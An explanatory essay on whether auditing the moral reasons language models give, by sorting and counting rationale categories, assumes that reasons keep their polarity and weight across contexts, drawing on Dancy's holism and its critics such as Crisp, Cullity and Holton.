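# Whether checking a model's moral reasons presupposes that reasons are context invariant

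## Checking a model's moral reasons as well as its verdicts

A rationale-level audit compares the moral reasons a language model gives with the moral reasons people give. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When someone asks a model whether it was wrong to skip a sister's wedding, it usually gives a judgment, called the verdict, and reasons for it, called the rationale. Most early tests of models' ethics graded only the verdict. Auditors of rationales also examine the reasons, usually by sorting them into categories such as harm or honesty and counting how often each category comes up.

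Moral philosophers disagree about whether a reason works the same way in every case. Some think it does, so that if honesty counts in favour of an act in one case, it counts in favour in all of them. Others think that what a reason does depends on the case. If they are right, it is unclear what anyone can learn about a model's values, or about what the model will say next, from a tally of its reasons across hundreds of different cases.

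### Why verdicts were not enough

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the model's judgments with some reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers. Only 33 papers asked the model for justifications, and 27 tried to assess how good the reasoning was. None checked whether the justification a model gave was what had led it to the verdict.

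A test that records only verdicts can't distinguish between judges who reach the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose Ana promises to drive a neighbour to hospital for treatment but goes to the beach instead, and the neighbour's condition gets worse. Two judges both call this wrong, one because of the broken promise and the other because of the harm. Now suppose a cousin had driven the neighbour in and no harm was done. The first judge will probably still say that Ana acted wrongly, while the second will have no objection. If Ana had made no promise but the neighbour had still got worse, the second judge may well object and the first may not.

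People can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, retells an observation by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the staff of the American commission for the protection of human research subjects. Its eleven members usually agreed on their recommendations, even quite detailed ones. But when they looked for the principles behind the agreement, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones, and "they could not agree why they agreed about it". That may be good enough for a commission, whose job is to produce recommendations, but the reasons matter more for a model, because it goes on to answer millions of questions that were in nobody's test set.

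In February 2026, Haas and co-authors, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, called for tests of moral competence in the journal *Nature*. In UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May, one of the co-authors, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The practical argument for such tests is about reliability. Before people let a model help allocate organ transplants, they would want to know that it will keep getting things right, and the co-authors think proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence of that.

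A model may perform well on moral tests without being morally competent, partly because models have absorbed the standard test questions along with the commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises this worry, known as the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and co-authors also point to brittleness, citing a case in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply.

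These proposals require, among other things, that a reason carry over from one case to another. Snoswell and colleagues hold that a justification has value only if the agent who gives it would treat the same considerations as "equally binding" in a similar case. A later essay, Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, emphasises coherence, meaning that an agent's judgments on relevantly different cases make sense together. Lazar argues that without coherence, nobody can know how a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations will relate to its behaviour in familiar ones. Lazar distinguishes coherence from robustness, which is giving the same output when the input changes only in morally irrelevant ways.

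Robustness to morally irrelevant changes is an uncontroversial requirement. To take UAB Reporter's example, deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday, and a model that judged otherwise would be malfunctioning. Models seem to meet at least one version of this requirement. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models still picked out substantially the same morally relevant features after researchers padded moral cases with non-moral noise. In the companion example, however, people frown on lying to a spouse unless the lie is part of a surprise party. The surprise party is morally relevant, and it is much harder to say what about the reason "it was a lie" should stay fixed.

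### The steps of an audit

An auditor chooses cases, collects verdicts and reasons from people and models, sorts the reasons into categories, counts the reasons in each category, compares the counts, and infers something from the difference. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took all of these steps in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which serves as a first example.

Their cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Models have very likely trained on that forum, so the researchers had a model rewrite each post as a plain retelling and then threw out every retelling the model could still trace to its source. That left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, each judgment with a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a rationale in the commenter's own words. They then asked each of ten models about every dilemma as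 many times as there were human judgments on it.

A language-model classifier extracted 3,783 distinct value expressions from the rationales, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". Clustering software grouped the expressions, and five annotators refined the groups into 60 values. Each value's category share was its fraction of all value mentions across the dilemmas. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for the people's top ten, although the two lists had nine values in common. From these and related figures, Russo and colleagues inferred that models draw on a narrower range of values than people do, which they call a pluralistic moral gap.

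Other auditors vary the method. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses 500 short scenarios and categories fixed in advance.

Counting rationales after sorting them into categories discards the details of the cases they came from. Each rationale sorted under "honesty" adds one to the total for honesty, whichever dilemma it came from and whether honesty counted for or against the act. One commenter might praise someone for owning up, another might excuse a wounding comment because it was at least honest, and a third might think honesty made the comment worse. All three would add the same amount to the total. Whether that loss matters depends on how the role of a reason varies from one case to the next.

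### The funny remark

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the problem with a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. Among friends at dinner, the humour is a reason to make the remark. During a eulogy, it may be a reason not to, because people will laugh. If someone is shouting for directions to the fire exit, it is irrelevant. An auditor who counted "it was funny" across these situations would get the number right but have very little idea what it meant.

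In philosophy, a consideration is a feature of a case that may bear on what to do, such as that a remark would be funny or that someone made a promise. Its polarity is whether it counts for or against the act, and its weight is how strongly it counts in the case at hand. A consideration is context invariant if it keeps the same polarity in every case or, on a more demanding reading, the same polarity and weight.

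Atomism about reasons is the view that a consideration which is a reason in one case is a reason wherever it occurs, and always counts in the same direction. Holism about reasons is the view that such a consideration may be no reason in another case, or may count in the opposite direction. Both names come from Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to defend holism. Holists usually explain these changes with modifiers, which are features of the context that switch a reason on or off, or strengthen or weaken it, without being reasons themselves. In the encyclopedia's example, a receptive audience enables the humour of a remark to count in its favour, and an unduly sombre mood that needs breaking makes the humour count for more.

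Holism is easy to overstate because it is a claim about what is possible. A holist says that any consideration *could* count differently in another case, but can still accept that a few in fact count the same way every time.

People often confuse the distinction between atomism and holism with the one between generalism and particularism. Generalists think morality is best understood through principles, such as "keep your promises" or "maximise happiness". Particularists deny that morality, or moral thought, depends on principles. Atomism and holism are instead views about how single reasons behave. Many particularists argue from holism, but philosophers dispute whether that argument succeeds.

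None of this casts doubt on whether models can notice moral considerations, and the evidence that they can has become fairly encouraging. *MOREBENCH* (2025) was designed to test how models reach moral decisions as well as which decisions they reach. By Lazar's account, the best models met roughly 60 to 70% of the criteria that philosophers had written for each case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) then had models write the criteria themselves. The models' criteria captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in the human ones and contained more than twice as many distinct considerations overall. This is good evidence that models can find the morally relevant facts and turn them into considerations. The same paper lists two further abilities, weighing conflicting considerations and recommending an action that fits the weighing, but a long list of considerations is not evidence of either.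 For example, two judges can write identical lists for the eulogy and disagree about whether the joke counts for or against it.

### How much stability, and for which conclusion

"Reasons are stable across contexts" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Here w(c) is what a given consideration contributes in case c. Its sign is the polarity, positive if the consideration favours the act and negative if it counts against it, and its size is the weight.

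The most demanding assumption is constant weight, which means that w(c) is the same number in every case where the consideration occurs. Breaking a promise to post a letter would then count against an act exactly as much as breaking a promise to hold a climber's rope. Few people would accept this assumption if it were stated outright, though any simple points system for moral cases works this way.

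Constant polarity is a weaker requirement, under which the sign of w(c) never changes but its size may. A broken promise always counts against an act, but it counts heavily in the cliff case and lightly in the postbox case. W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who listed "prima facie duties" around 1930, held roughly this view. He thought a duty such as gratitude always gives us some reason to act, even when a more important duty overrides it.

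Variation can also follow a pattern. Both the sign and the size of w(c) may change, but a rule links them to the modifiers present in the case. Humour counts in favour of a remark when the audience will enjoy it and against it when the occasion is solemn, and someone who knew the whole rule could predict how humour would count in a new case. Atomists reject such reversals. Many holists can accept them, and the more radical particularists doubt that anyone could write down the full rule.

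These assumptions cannot all be ranked from strongest to weakest. Constant weight implies constant polarity. But a reason's polarity can stay constant while its weight varies without any statable pattern, and a perfectly regular pattern can include reversals of polarity.

Dancy and Ross disagree about moral reasons themselves, but an auditor has evidence only about how certain judges, human or artificial, treat considerations. A judge might count every lie against an act even if holism is true, or vary in whether it counts lying for or against an act even if holism is false. So an auditor can start work without settling the philosophical debate. The judges in the audit only need to treat a consideration consistently enough to support the conclusion the auditor wants to draw.

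Auditors draw different kinds of conclusions. The most modest kind describes what the judges said, for example, "In these dilemmas, autonomy took 22.3% of the models' value mentions and 5.5% of the people's." This description is true if the sorting and the arithmetic are right.

A diagnosis goes further and attributes different values to the two groups. This step is easy to miss because the wording barely changes. Russo and colleagues sometimes write of the values that models "express" and sometimes of the values that models "rely on", but readers can check only the expressed values against the rationales. Relying on a value means letting it influence the verdict, and a judge can mention a value that had no influence or leave out one that did.

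A prediction is about cases outside the audit. An auditor who finds that the model's reasons differ from people's predicts that its verdicts will differ too when the circumstances change, as the two judges' verdicts did once the cousin arrived with a car. Much of the interest in rationales comes from the hope of making such predictions, and Machidon and colleagues appeal to this hope when they warn that models may generalise differently in new cases.

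An auditor might only describe a model's moral reasons, or might also offer a diagnosis or a prediction. Each of these conclusions might assume that a reason always has the same weight, that it always counts on the same side, that it varies in a pattern, or none of these. Which conclusion needs which kind of stability?

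## How a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another

In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Jonathan Dancy argued for holism largely through examples. In one of them, Little Joe squishes worms in the rain for fun. Enjoying something is usually a reason to do it, but Dancy thinks Joe's enjoyment is a reason for him not to squish the worms. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, uses a crueler version, in which Tyler tortures a cat for fun. Anyone who found out that Tyler had enjoyed it would probably think worse of what he did, and it would be strange to cite his enjoyment in defense of the act.

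In other examples the consideration stops being a reason either way. When Maya borrows a book from Tom, that normally gives her a reason to return it to him. Dancy holds that if Tom stole the book from a library, the fact that she borrowed it from him gives her no reason to return it to him. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he says much the same about a promise made under duress. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, lists the worms, the book and the promise among Dancy's favourite cases and sets out several ways to resist them.

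One reply is to disagree about the case. A hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, can insist that Tyler's pleasure counts in favour of the torture, while the cat's pain counts far more heavily against it. On this view, we recoil because enjoying torture shows a bad character, and we mistake our judgment of Tyler for a judgment of the act. The reply is coherent but plausible for only a few of Dancy's cases.

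Dancy's later work relies less on moral examples and more on a comparison with nonmoral reasons. The main example in *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the same look is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. It is then no evidence at all for red, rather than weak evidence that has been outweighed. Ordinary reasons for action seem to vary too. That something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if the law interferes in private life and somebody wants to protest. Dancy thinks it would be very odd if moral reasons alone followed a different logic, especially as nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral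 ones.

This argument probably creates no more than what Dancy calls "a sort of presumption". Some philosophers would say that knowing about the drug gives me a separate reason, which outweighs the red look without making it count the other way. According to the seminar handout, the drug case may also be atypical. It is much harder to imagine such a switch in whatever gives me reason to believe that 1 + 2 = 3, or that I exist.

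### Favourers and modifiers

If a promise counts in one case and not in another, some other difference between the cases must explain why, and Dancy agrees. Much of *Ethics Without Principles* is about how such differences affect reasons. A favourer is a consideration that is itself a reason for an act. Modifiers include enablers, which switch a favourer on, disablers, which switch it off, intensifiers, which strengthen it, and attenuators, which weaken it.

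Vorobej (2012) goes through Dancy's illustrations in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*. A woman is in trouble and needs help, which is a reason for me to help her. My being the only other person around is an intensifier, because it strengthens that reason without being a reason to help anybody on its own. If the trouble is all her own fault, that is an attenuator, because it weakens the reason.

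Enablers are easiest to see in Dancy's example about promising. Someone reasons: I promised to do this, nobody forced me to promise, I am able to do it, and I have no greater reason not to, so I ought to do it. Only the promise favours the act. Nobody has ever forced me to promise to paint your fence, and that gives me no reason to paint it. But Dancy thinks my promise would give me no reason either if I had made it under duress or were unable to paint, so the freedom and the ability are enablers.

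Vorobej corrects Dancy's statement that "in the absence of" the ability, the promise would give no reason to act. The reason disappears only if the speaker is in fact unable to do the thing, not whenever the speaker leaves the ability out of the argument, as Dancy's wording literally implies. This matters for reading rationales because people often leave enablers out. "Because I promised" is a good answer to most people who ask, and they take the freedom and the ability for granted. So a set of rationales will usually contain the favourers and omit much of the context that made them favourers.

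### Disabling and outweighing

The last step in the promising example, that I have no greater reason not to do the act, works differently from the others. If I do have a greater reason not to, my promise still counts in favour of the act but is outweighed.

Suppose Leila has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday her father falls seriously ill, and she ought to stay with him. The illness outweighs her promise, but the promise still counts, which is why she should ring her friend, apologise and perhaps offer another day. Omar has made the same promise to a neighbour and his father is also ill, but the neighbour got the promise by threatening to hurt Omar's dog. If Dancy is right, the threat disables Omar's promise, so he owes the neighbour nothing for having made it. Neither Leila nor Omar should turn up on Saturday, so anyone who looked only at the verdicts would miss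 this difference.

The difference appears if both fathers recover overnight. Suppose a father's illness contributes −5 to the case for going, Leila's promise +3, and Omar's promise 0. These numbers are only an illustration, since Dancy denies that reasons generally add up like this. The totals are −2 for Leila and −5 for Omar. Without the illness, they become +3 and 0. Leila then has to go and carry boxes, but Omar doesn't, because his promise is a disabled reason and contributes nothing even when nothing opposes it.

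Chwang, who also holds that coerced promises have no moral force, points out that the promiser may still have to do what they promised for some other reason. Omar, for example, might have to help if the neighbour's children would otherwise sleep on bare floors. He and Leila might then both explain their help by saying "I did promise", although only Leila's promise gives her a reason to help.

Disabling a reason only removes its force, whereas Tyler's pleasure seems to count against the act. The seminar handout suggests adding "flippers", features that reverse a reason, to Dancy's list. Promises are harder to flip than pleasures. Dancy imagines someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises. If they then promise to come to dinner, that promise looks, if anything, like a reason to stay away. Dancy more or less admits that the case is contrived, but a holist needs only a possible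 case.

### How much Dancy claims

Berker states a strong form of holism, on which every non-moral feature that is a reason for or against an act in one possible context is a reason on the other side, or no reason at all, in another. Because the claim is about possible contexts, it could hold even for a feature that counts the same way in every actual case.

Dancy does not quite hold the strong form of holism. As Berker notes, in 2000 he conceded that there might be a "privileged few" reasons that no context can change, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. By 2004 his position was that if some reasons are invariant, this is because of their particular content, not simply because they are reasons. Roger Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?*, calls the two positions strong holism, which rules out invariant reasons, and weak holism, which allows them.

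Weak holism is much easier to defend, since a single convincing case of variation shows that reasons as such need not be invariant. But it also implies less about any given reason. A weak holist has to examine cruelty and dishonesty individually to find out whether either can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

### The reply that the real reason is longer

Atomists have an obvious reply to the worm and cat examples: Dancy has stated only part of the reason. On their view, the reason that normally favours an act is that it would bring *innocent* pleasure. Tyler's pleasure isn't innocent, so that reason is absent from his case and hasn't changed polarity. Similarly, Leila has a reason because she *freely* promised, whereas Omar didn't promise freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry on the debate lists Jonathan Bennett, Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph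 Raz as philosophers who have proposed such "whole" reasons.

Raz's argument starts from the thought that nothing about value is arbitrary. If pleasure is a reason in one case and not in another, some difference between the cases explains this. That difference is relevant to evaluating the act, and Raz thinks whatever is relevant to evaluating an act belongs among the reasons for and against it.

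Dancy replies that the longer reason isn't a reason. The atomist starts with "I promised". Someone objects that I might have promised to do something immoral, so the atomist adds that the act is not immoral. Someone else brings up duress, so the atomist adds that too, and there is no obvious place to stop. Dancy thinks the result is "an elaborate guarantee" that something mentioned in it counts in favour of the act, and that what counts in favour is still the promise.

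As it stands, the argument from promising begs the question. The seminar handout points out that the atomist never agreed that "freely" was a separate enabler added to the promise. For the atomist, the reason was a free promise from the start. Each side has its own way of deciding where a reason ends, and the promising example alone doesn't show which is better.

Longer reasons may also be of little use in practice. Price worries that if reasons are large complexes of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and it will become doubtful whether people act for reasons at all. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, make the related point that a reason that includes all the circumstances of its case can't change polarity elsewhere, because it never occurs in another case. Atomism would then be true but would imply nothing about how any repeatable consideration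 counts in different cases.

Not every longer reason is that long, though. The handout's author finds it hard to think of more than three or four enablers for any of Dancy's cases, and "she freely promised" must apply to thousands of people every day. Pleasure is a harder case because "innocent" is difficult to spell out in descriptive terms, as Garrett Cullity shows in the first half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). Excluding sadism isn't enough, because some malice isn't sadistic, some people enjoy watching harm without any malice, and some enjoy destroying things when nobody gets hurt. An atomist who wants a reason that is both short and reliable seems to need a word that already contains a moral judgment, such as "innocuous" or "permissible".

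Cullity also thinks the argument for longer reasons rests on a fallacy. Suppose the trees beside a vineyard never flower before the grape harvest. If they had flowered early this year, the birds would have left the grapes alone, but nobody would explain the damage by saying the trees didn't flower early, because nobody expected them to. Explanations leave out what is normal. For Cullity, a reason must be something that could move a rational person to act, and being moved by a reason involves explaining the act to oneself. Suppose someone goes to the pub because it will be fun. If the fun were malicious, it would not be a reason to go, but it doesn't follow that "and it isn't malicious" is part of the reason.

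An atomist might answer that Cullity has described how people think about their reasons and left open what makes an act right. Even if so, the account fits rationales very well, because a rationale records how somebody explains a judgment, and people write "it would be fun" rather than "it would be permissibly enjoyable".

Hooker challenges the distinction between reasons and modifiers more directly, arguing in *Moral Particularism and the Real World* that we can do without it. According to Vorobej, Hooker holds that some of Dancy's examples contain one complex reason and others contain two or more ordinary reasons working independently. (Hooker adds that the distinction wouldn't establish particularism anyway, which is a separate dispute.) Vorobej would keep a simpler distinction, between considerations that are relevant on their own and considerations that only alter the strength of others.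 Even then, some examples are hard to classify. For instance, "I promised freely" could be a reason together with its enabler, or a single reason.

Holists need some version of the distinction. Without it, every change in context would produce a new reason, so they couldn't explain how the same consideration can be a reason in one case and not in another. Raz and Dancy disagree about whether the bare fact "he enjoyed it" is ever the whole reason. An auditor doesn't need to resolve that disagreement, because both accept that the fact can accompany a point in favour of an act, a point against it, or neither.

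### Ultimate reasons and presumptive reasons

Crisp also objects that Dancy's examples all involve non-ultimate reasons. Having borrowed a book is a reason to return it because returning it is usually just. If Tom, who lent the book, turns out to be a thief, justice no longer requires giving it back to him, so the borrowing stops mattering. Justice itself counts in the same direction in both cases. Kirchin (2003), in *Particularism, Generalism and the Counting Argument*, quotes Crisp's explanation that justice is ultimate because, once I have shown that my act is just, "you cannot go on to ask whether I have any ground for doing it".

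Crisp also thinks that some universal principles are hard to see as anything but invariant, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Tyler's torture of the cat fits this principle rather well. Philosophers can argue about which way Tyler's pleasure counts, but on nearly anyone's view the cat's pain counts against the torture.

In Cullity's version of weak particularism about reasons, some descriptive considerations, such as enjoyment, can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others never change in this way. The clearest example of one that never changes is that an act would inflict suffering on others for one's own enjoyment, which always counts against the act. Cullity argues that even if somebody had to hurt an evil megalomaniac to save the world, it would be wrong to do it for the enjoyment.

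Enjoyment, promises and laws give us more reasons like this, because each has a content (what the person enjoys, what they promised, what the law commands) that can be good or bad. If the description leaves the content open, the consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. If the description includes a bad content, as in "annoying someone for fun", the consideration counts the same way in every case. Cullity calls the open kind presumptive reasons, meaning that they count unless something undermines them, as an evil purpose undermines a promise.

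Dancy's notion of a default reason is close to this. McNaughton and Rawling quote his metaphor that some considerations "arrive switched on", though circumstances may switch them off. We need an explanation only when a promise doesn't give us a reason. Cullity goes further and proposes that a promise fails to give a reason when its content violates some other norm that a good person would recognise, such as kindness. This works for a promise to commit a murder but not obviously for Omar's promise to carry furniture, and Cullity presents the account as only a start.

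Dancy allows that a few reasons may be invariant, so he and Cullity are closer than they first appear. They still differ over how exceptional such reasons are. Dancy thinks there may be a handful, while Cullity's recipe could produce any number of them.

### Justice, cruelty and undeserved harm

McNaughton and Rawling think that descriptive considerations, such as that an act is a lie, can change polarity, but that certain evaluative ones can't. In their view, it always counts against an act that it would cause someone undeserved harm or breach fidelity, meaning the faith that someone has placed in us. They call these universal reasons. They agree with Dancy that a lie may be unobjectionable in a game that requires lying. But they think that whenever a lie is morally objectionable, some universal reason is also present, for example that the lie harms an innocent person or betrays someone's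 trust.

Dancy rejects this on two grounds. The first is that evaluative considerations vary too. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but Dancy doesn't think its being considerate gives anyone a reason to do it, given what the torturer is doing. A cruel response may also sometimes be what the situation calls for. A generalist can reply that we should at least regret having to be cruel, and that this regret shows the cruelty still counted against the act. Kirchin, who sides with Dancy, accepts this for some cases but not all. If someone needs a lesson, and the distress is what teaches it, we may approve of the cruelty itself.

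Dancy's second ground is that McNaughton and Rawling give no argument that variable reasons need invariable ones behind them. They concede this, and regard universal reasons simply as part of how things are, not as needed for anything.

Critics of Dancy reply that some considerations plainly matter more than others, and that a holist has trouble saying why. Crisp asks why serious harm so often matters when the fact that it happened on a Tuesday never does. Dancy raises the same difficulty, using the number of leaves on a tree as his example, and answers it with default reasons. Kirchin adds that generalists haven't explained the difference either. Saying that justice always counts in the same direction describes its special status but doesn't explain where that status comes from.

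The torturer's brow is a persuasive example, but it is hard to find an equally persuasive one for justice or undeserved harm, perhaps because of what the words mean. To call a harm undeserved, I first have to consider who suffered it and what they had done, which already takes into account most of the circumstances that might have changed whether it counts for or against an act. McNaughton and Rawling admit something like this about fidelity, because they think the notion itself implies that one always has reason not to breach it. Evaluative considerations may well be as stable as they say, but the variation remains, because people who would otherwise have disagreed about whether a harm counts against an act will disagree about whether to call it undeserved.

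### "Keeping promises" and "harm" as categories

An auditor might sort reasons under the heading "keeping promises". If Ross was right that promises always bind to some degree, every promise counts in favour of keeping it, though some count for very little. An atomist who believes in whole reasons would say that the heading covers both promises like Leila's, which are reasons, and promises like Omar's, which only resemble reasons. Cullity and Dancy would expect most promises to count in favour, and would check for exceptions before assuming that any particular one does. McNaughton and Rawling would advise the auditor to change the heading to "fidelity", which has a fixed polarity, and to accept that somebody must then decide whether Omar's neighbour had any claim on his good faith.

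"Harm" is more difficult because the word can be descriptive or evaluative. If it means only pain or distress, Dancy gave a counterexample in 1993. Suppose every right action grieves Satan. His pain is no reason to stop acting rightly. If "harm" means undeserved harm, Satan's pain presumably doesn't qualify, and McNaughton and Rawling would say that whatever does qualify counts against the act.

Even so, McNaughton and Rawling's universal reasons can also count in the other direction. On a freezing day in Moscow, the cold is a reason to wear a coat and, for a visitor who hopes to impress tough hosts, a reason not to. They apply the same thought to harm. Someone threatens to inflict undeserved harm on several people unless you inflict it on one. The fact that your act would cause undeserved harm still counts against it, but also counts in its favour, because causing that harm is the only way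 to prevent more of it. One judge might cite undeserved harm as the reason to refuse and another as the reason to comply, and both answers would go under the same heading.

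## Whether reasons that depend on context still follow a pattern

Many particularists infer from holism that no principle can capture how reasons vary with context. Other philosophers accept holism but reject that conclusion. This dispute matters to auditors because a reason that counts for an action in one context and against it in another causes little trouble for an audit if someone can state in advance when it will change.

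### Principles that mention the context

Richard Holton, who wrote the second half of Cullity and Holton, uses a compost heap to illustrate the difference between holism and particularism. The worms in the heap do best at a certain acidity. Something strongly alkaline will help a heap that is too acidic and harm one that already has too much lime, so nobody can tell from the material alone whether adding it would be good. Gardeners can still have principles about compost, but those principles have to refer to the state of the heap as well as the material.

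Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, make a similar point about Kant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kant arguably thought that the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour only if the happiness, and the way of getting it, are consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme moral law. One version of this law requires people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. Any other happiness, such as a swindler's at a successful fraud, is no reason at all for the act. On this reading, Kant was a holist about happiness while also being one of the firmest believers in principles among philosophers.

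Väyrynen's *Reasons and Moral Principles* gives a principle of this sort for promises. In full, the principle is that, necessarily, if someone has promised to do something, that is a reason for them to do it, unless they promised under deception or duress. In the earlier notation, w(c) is positive for a promise when neither deception nor duress is present and zero when either is. A principle can also cover reversals. For example, pleasure might count in favour of an act when the pleasure is innocent and against the act when the pleasure is sadistic.

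An atomist would say instead that a free and informed promise is always a reason. Both principles apply to exactly the same promises, so an auditor who checks a model's judgments against one also checks them against the other. Väyrynen thinks the two may still differ as explanations if Dancy is right to separate reasons from enablers.

Holton thinks that to get from holism to particularism, a particularist must also claim that there is no end to the considerations that can matter. Particularists often claim this. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, quote Dancy's remark that "there is no limit to the number of properties" that can be important on occasion. If a generalist adds an exception for promises made under duress, a particularist will think of a promise made while delirious, and then of another case.

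But an auditor doesn't need a complete list of modifiers. A test with 500 scenarios contains a limited number of them, and a principle that lists those is enough for the test and probably for similar new cases. Within those limits, the auditor can check a rule that has no exceptions, and a single freely made promise that the model treats as irrelevant would be a counterexample.

### Cosmic accidents

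Dancy now accepts that holism and principles are compatible, but replies that holism would make true principles "cosmic accidents". If how a reason counts depends on its context, nothing guarantees that the changes will follow a pattern anybody can state. They might happen to follow one, but in his view moral philosophers would be foolish to devote themselves to looking for it, since it would be a coincidence.

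Philosophers disagree about how to understand this argument. Väyrynen suggests the idea may be that it would be lucky if killing and stealing were so regularly wrong. Generalists answer that whether a pattern is an accident depends on what underlies it. Suppose that being good is the same thing as being a non-malicious pleasure. Then some pleasures are good and others aren't, as holists would expect, but the principle that separates them is not an accident. Hardly anyone believes this theory, but the generalist only needs it to show that holism and non-accidental principles could both be true. To show that principles in fact underlie morality, a generalist has to defend a theory that people might accept.

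Accidental patterns are a problem for auditors too, because a summary of past cases doesn't support conclusions about what would happen in different ones. If every liar in a test set happened to be left-handed, a model might condemn all their lies, but auditors couldn't conclude from this how it treats right-handed liars. However, patterns in judgments usually have a cause, such as a person's upbringing or a model's training. A model could therefore follow a stable pattern even if moral reasons themselves followed one only by accident. Auditors need evidence that whatever produced the pattern in the test will also affect the model's judgments in new cases.

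### Presumptions and their exceptions

Crisp's question about why harm matters and Tuesdays don't is especially awkward for Margaret Little, a particularist who once wrote that even shoelace colour or the day of the week may matter morally, given a rich enough story. McKeever and Ridge object that such views flatten the moral landscape. Hicks (2014) defends particularists against this objection in *Particularism Doesn’t Flatten*.

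Dancy's own solution is to treat some features as default reasons. On this view, the fact that a statement would be a lie is a reason not to say it, unless something prevents it from being one. Shoelace colour is a reason only if something in the context makes it one. A feature can also be a default reason on one side only. If an act would cause pain, that counts against it without any special explanation. Some particularists think pain can also count in favour of an act, for instance when it is an essential part of an athletic achievement, but then we have to cite the athletics to explain why.

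McKeever and Ridge raise two objections to Dancy's notion of a default reason, which he defines as a reason that needs no enabler. The first is that every reason needs at least one enabler, since nothing can be a reason for someone to do what they can't do. Dancy could avoid this objection by ignoring enablers that all reasons share. The second is harder to avoid. Suppose pleasure is a reason only when it isn't sadistic. We could call sadism a disabler, which would make pleasure a default reason, or call the absence of sadism an enabler, which would not. McKeever and Ridge think both descriptions express the same view, so the difference between default and other reasons can't lie in the nature of pleasure itself. They allow that a more modest, pragmatic version of the distinction may be defensible.

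An auditor needs only a modest version of the claim that reasons follow a pattern, such as a presumption that promises give reasons. If a model treats a promise as a reason, the auditor doesn't need an explanation. If it treats the promise as giving no reason, the auditor can look for something in the case that explains this, such as a threat that forced the promise, and record an anomaly if there is nothing. The list of exceptions can grow as new cases come in.

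Little and Mark Lance propose generalisations that are meant to explain more than a presumption does. On their account, "lying is wrong" means that lying is wrong in privileged conditions, the conditions that reveal the nature of lying. Lying to a murderer about where the victim is hiding falls outside those conditions, and so does lying in a game where deception is part of the fun. In *Etične splošnosti in partikularizem*, a Slovenian survey of such views, Strahovnik (2006) compares these generalisations to the claim that fish eggs develop into fish. Most fish eggs are eaten by other animals, but the claim is still true and captures something important about fish eggs.

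So counting cases can't test a generalisation about privileged conditions. A model might approve of most of the lies in a test set because the set was full of games and white lies. The auditor would have to decide which cases are privileged before looking at any verdicts, because otherwise they could too easily blame every awkward verdict on unusual conditions. As Strahovnik explains, understanding such a generalisation also involves knowing how far the present case departs from the privileged conditions and what adjustment this calls for. An auditor could check this by comparing the model's judgments inside and outside those conditions. The result would be a presumption that applies under fixed conditions, and judging the remaining cases would still take some skill.

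### Rules without a list of exceptions

Holton tries to keep strict rules without listing their exceptions. For lying, the rule is "If an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong." Here "that's it" means that no true principle that is more specific gives an incompatible verdict on the facts of the case.

Holton adds "that's it" because, in deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. So if "this is a lie" and "all lies are wrong" were both true, the act would be wrong even after we learned about the murderer at the door. Holton's phrase adds a premise that the murderer makes false. The original argument is still valid, but one of its premises is false, and an argument that mentions the murderer replaces it.

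One possible objection is that adding "that's it" amounts to saying that lying is wrong except when it isn't. Holton replies that other theories need something similar. A utilitarian who lists the pleasures and pains that an act would cause must add that there are no others. Holton also discusses a more technical worry, that someone could insert an irrelevant truth such as "grass is green" into a true principle and use the result to supersede any argument that relies on a false one. No case would then refute the false principle. Holton answers that genuine moral principles contain no idle clauses, but admits that the details still need work.

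Holton calls the resulting position principled particularism. Every true moral verdict follows from some true principle and the facts, but no finite set of principles yields all the true verdicts. Holton compares this with arithmetic, where Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths. An auditor can use such principles to examine justifications one at a time. If a model calls an act wrong "because it was a lie", its justification implies that nothing else in the case changes the verdict, and the auditor can look for something that does. The principles are much less useful for prediction. Holton thinks we can't use them to work out what to do in a new case, because we never know which ones to start from.

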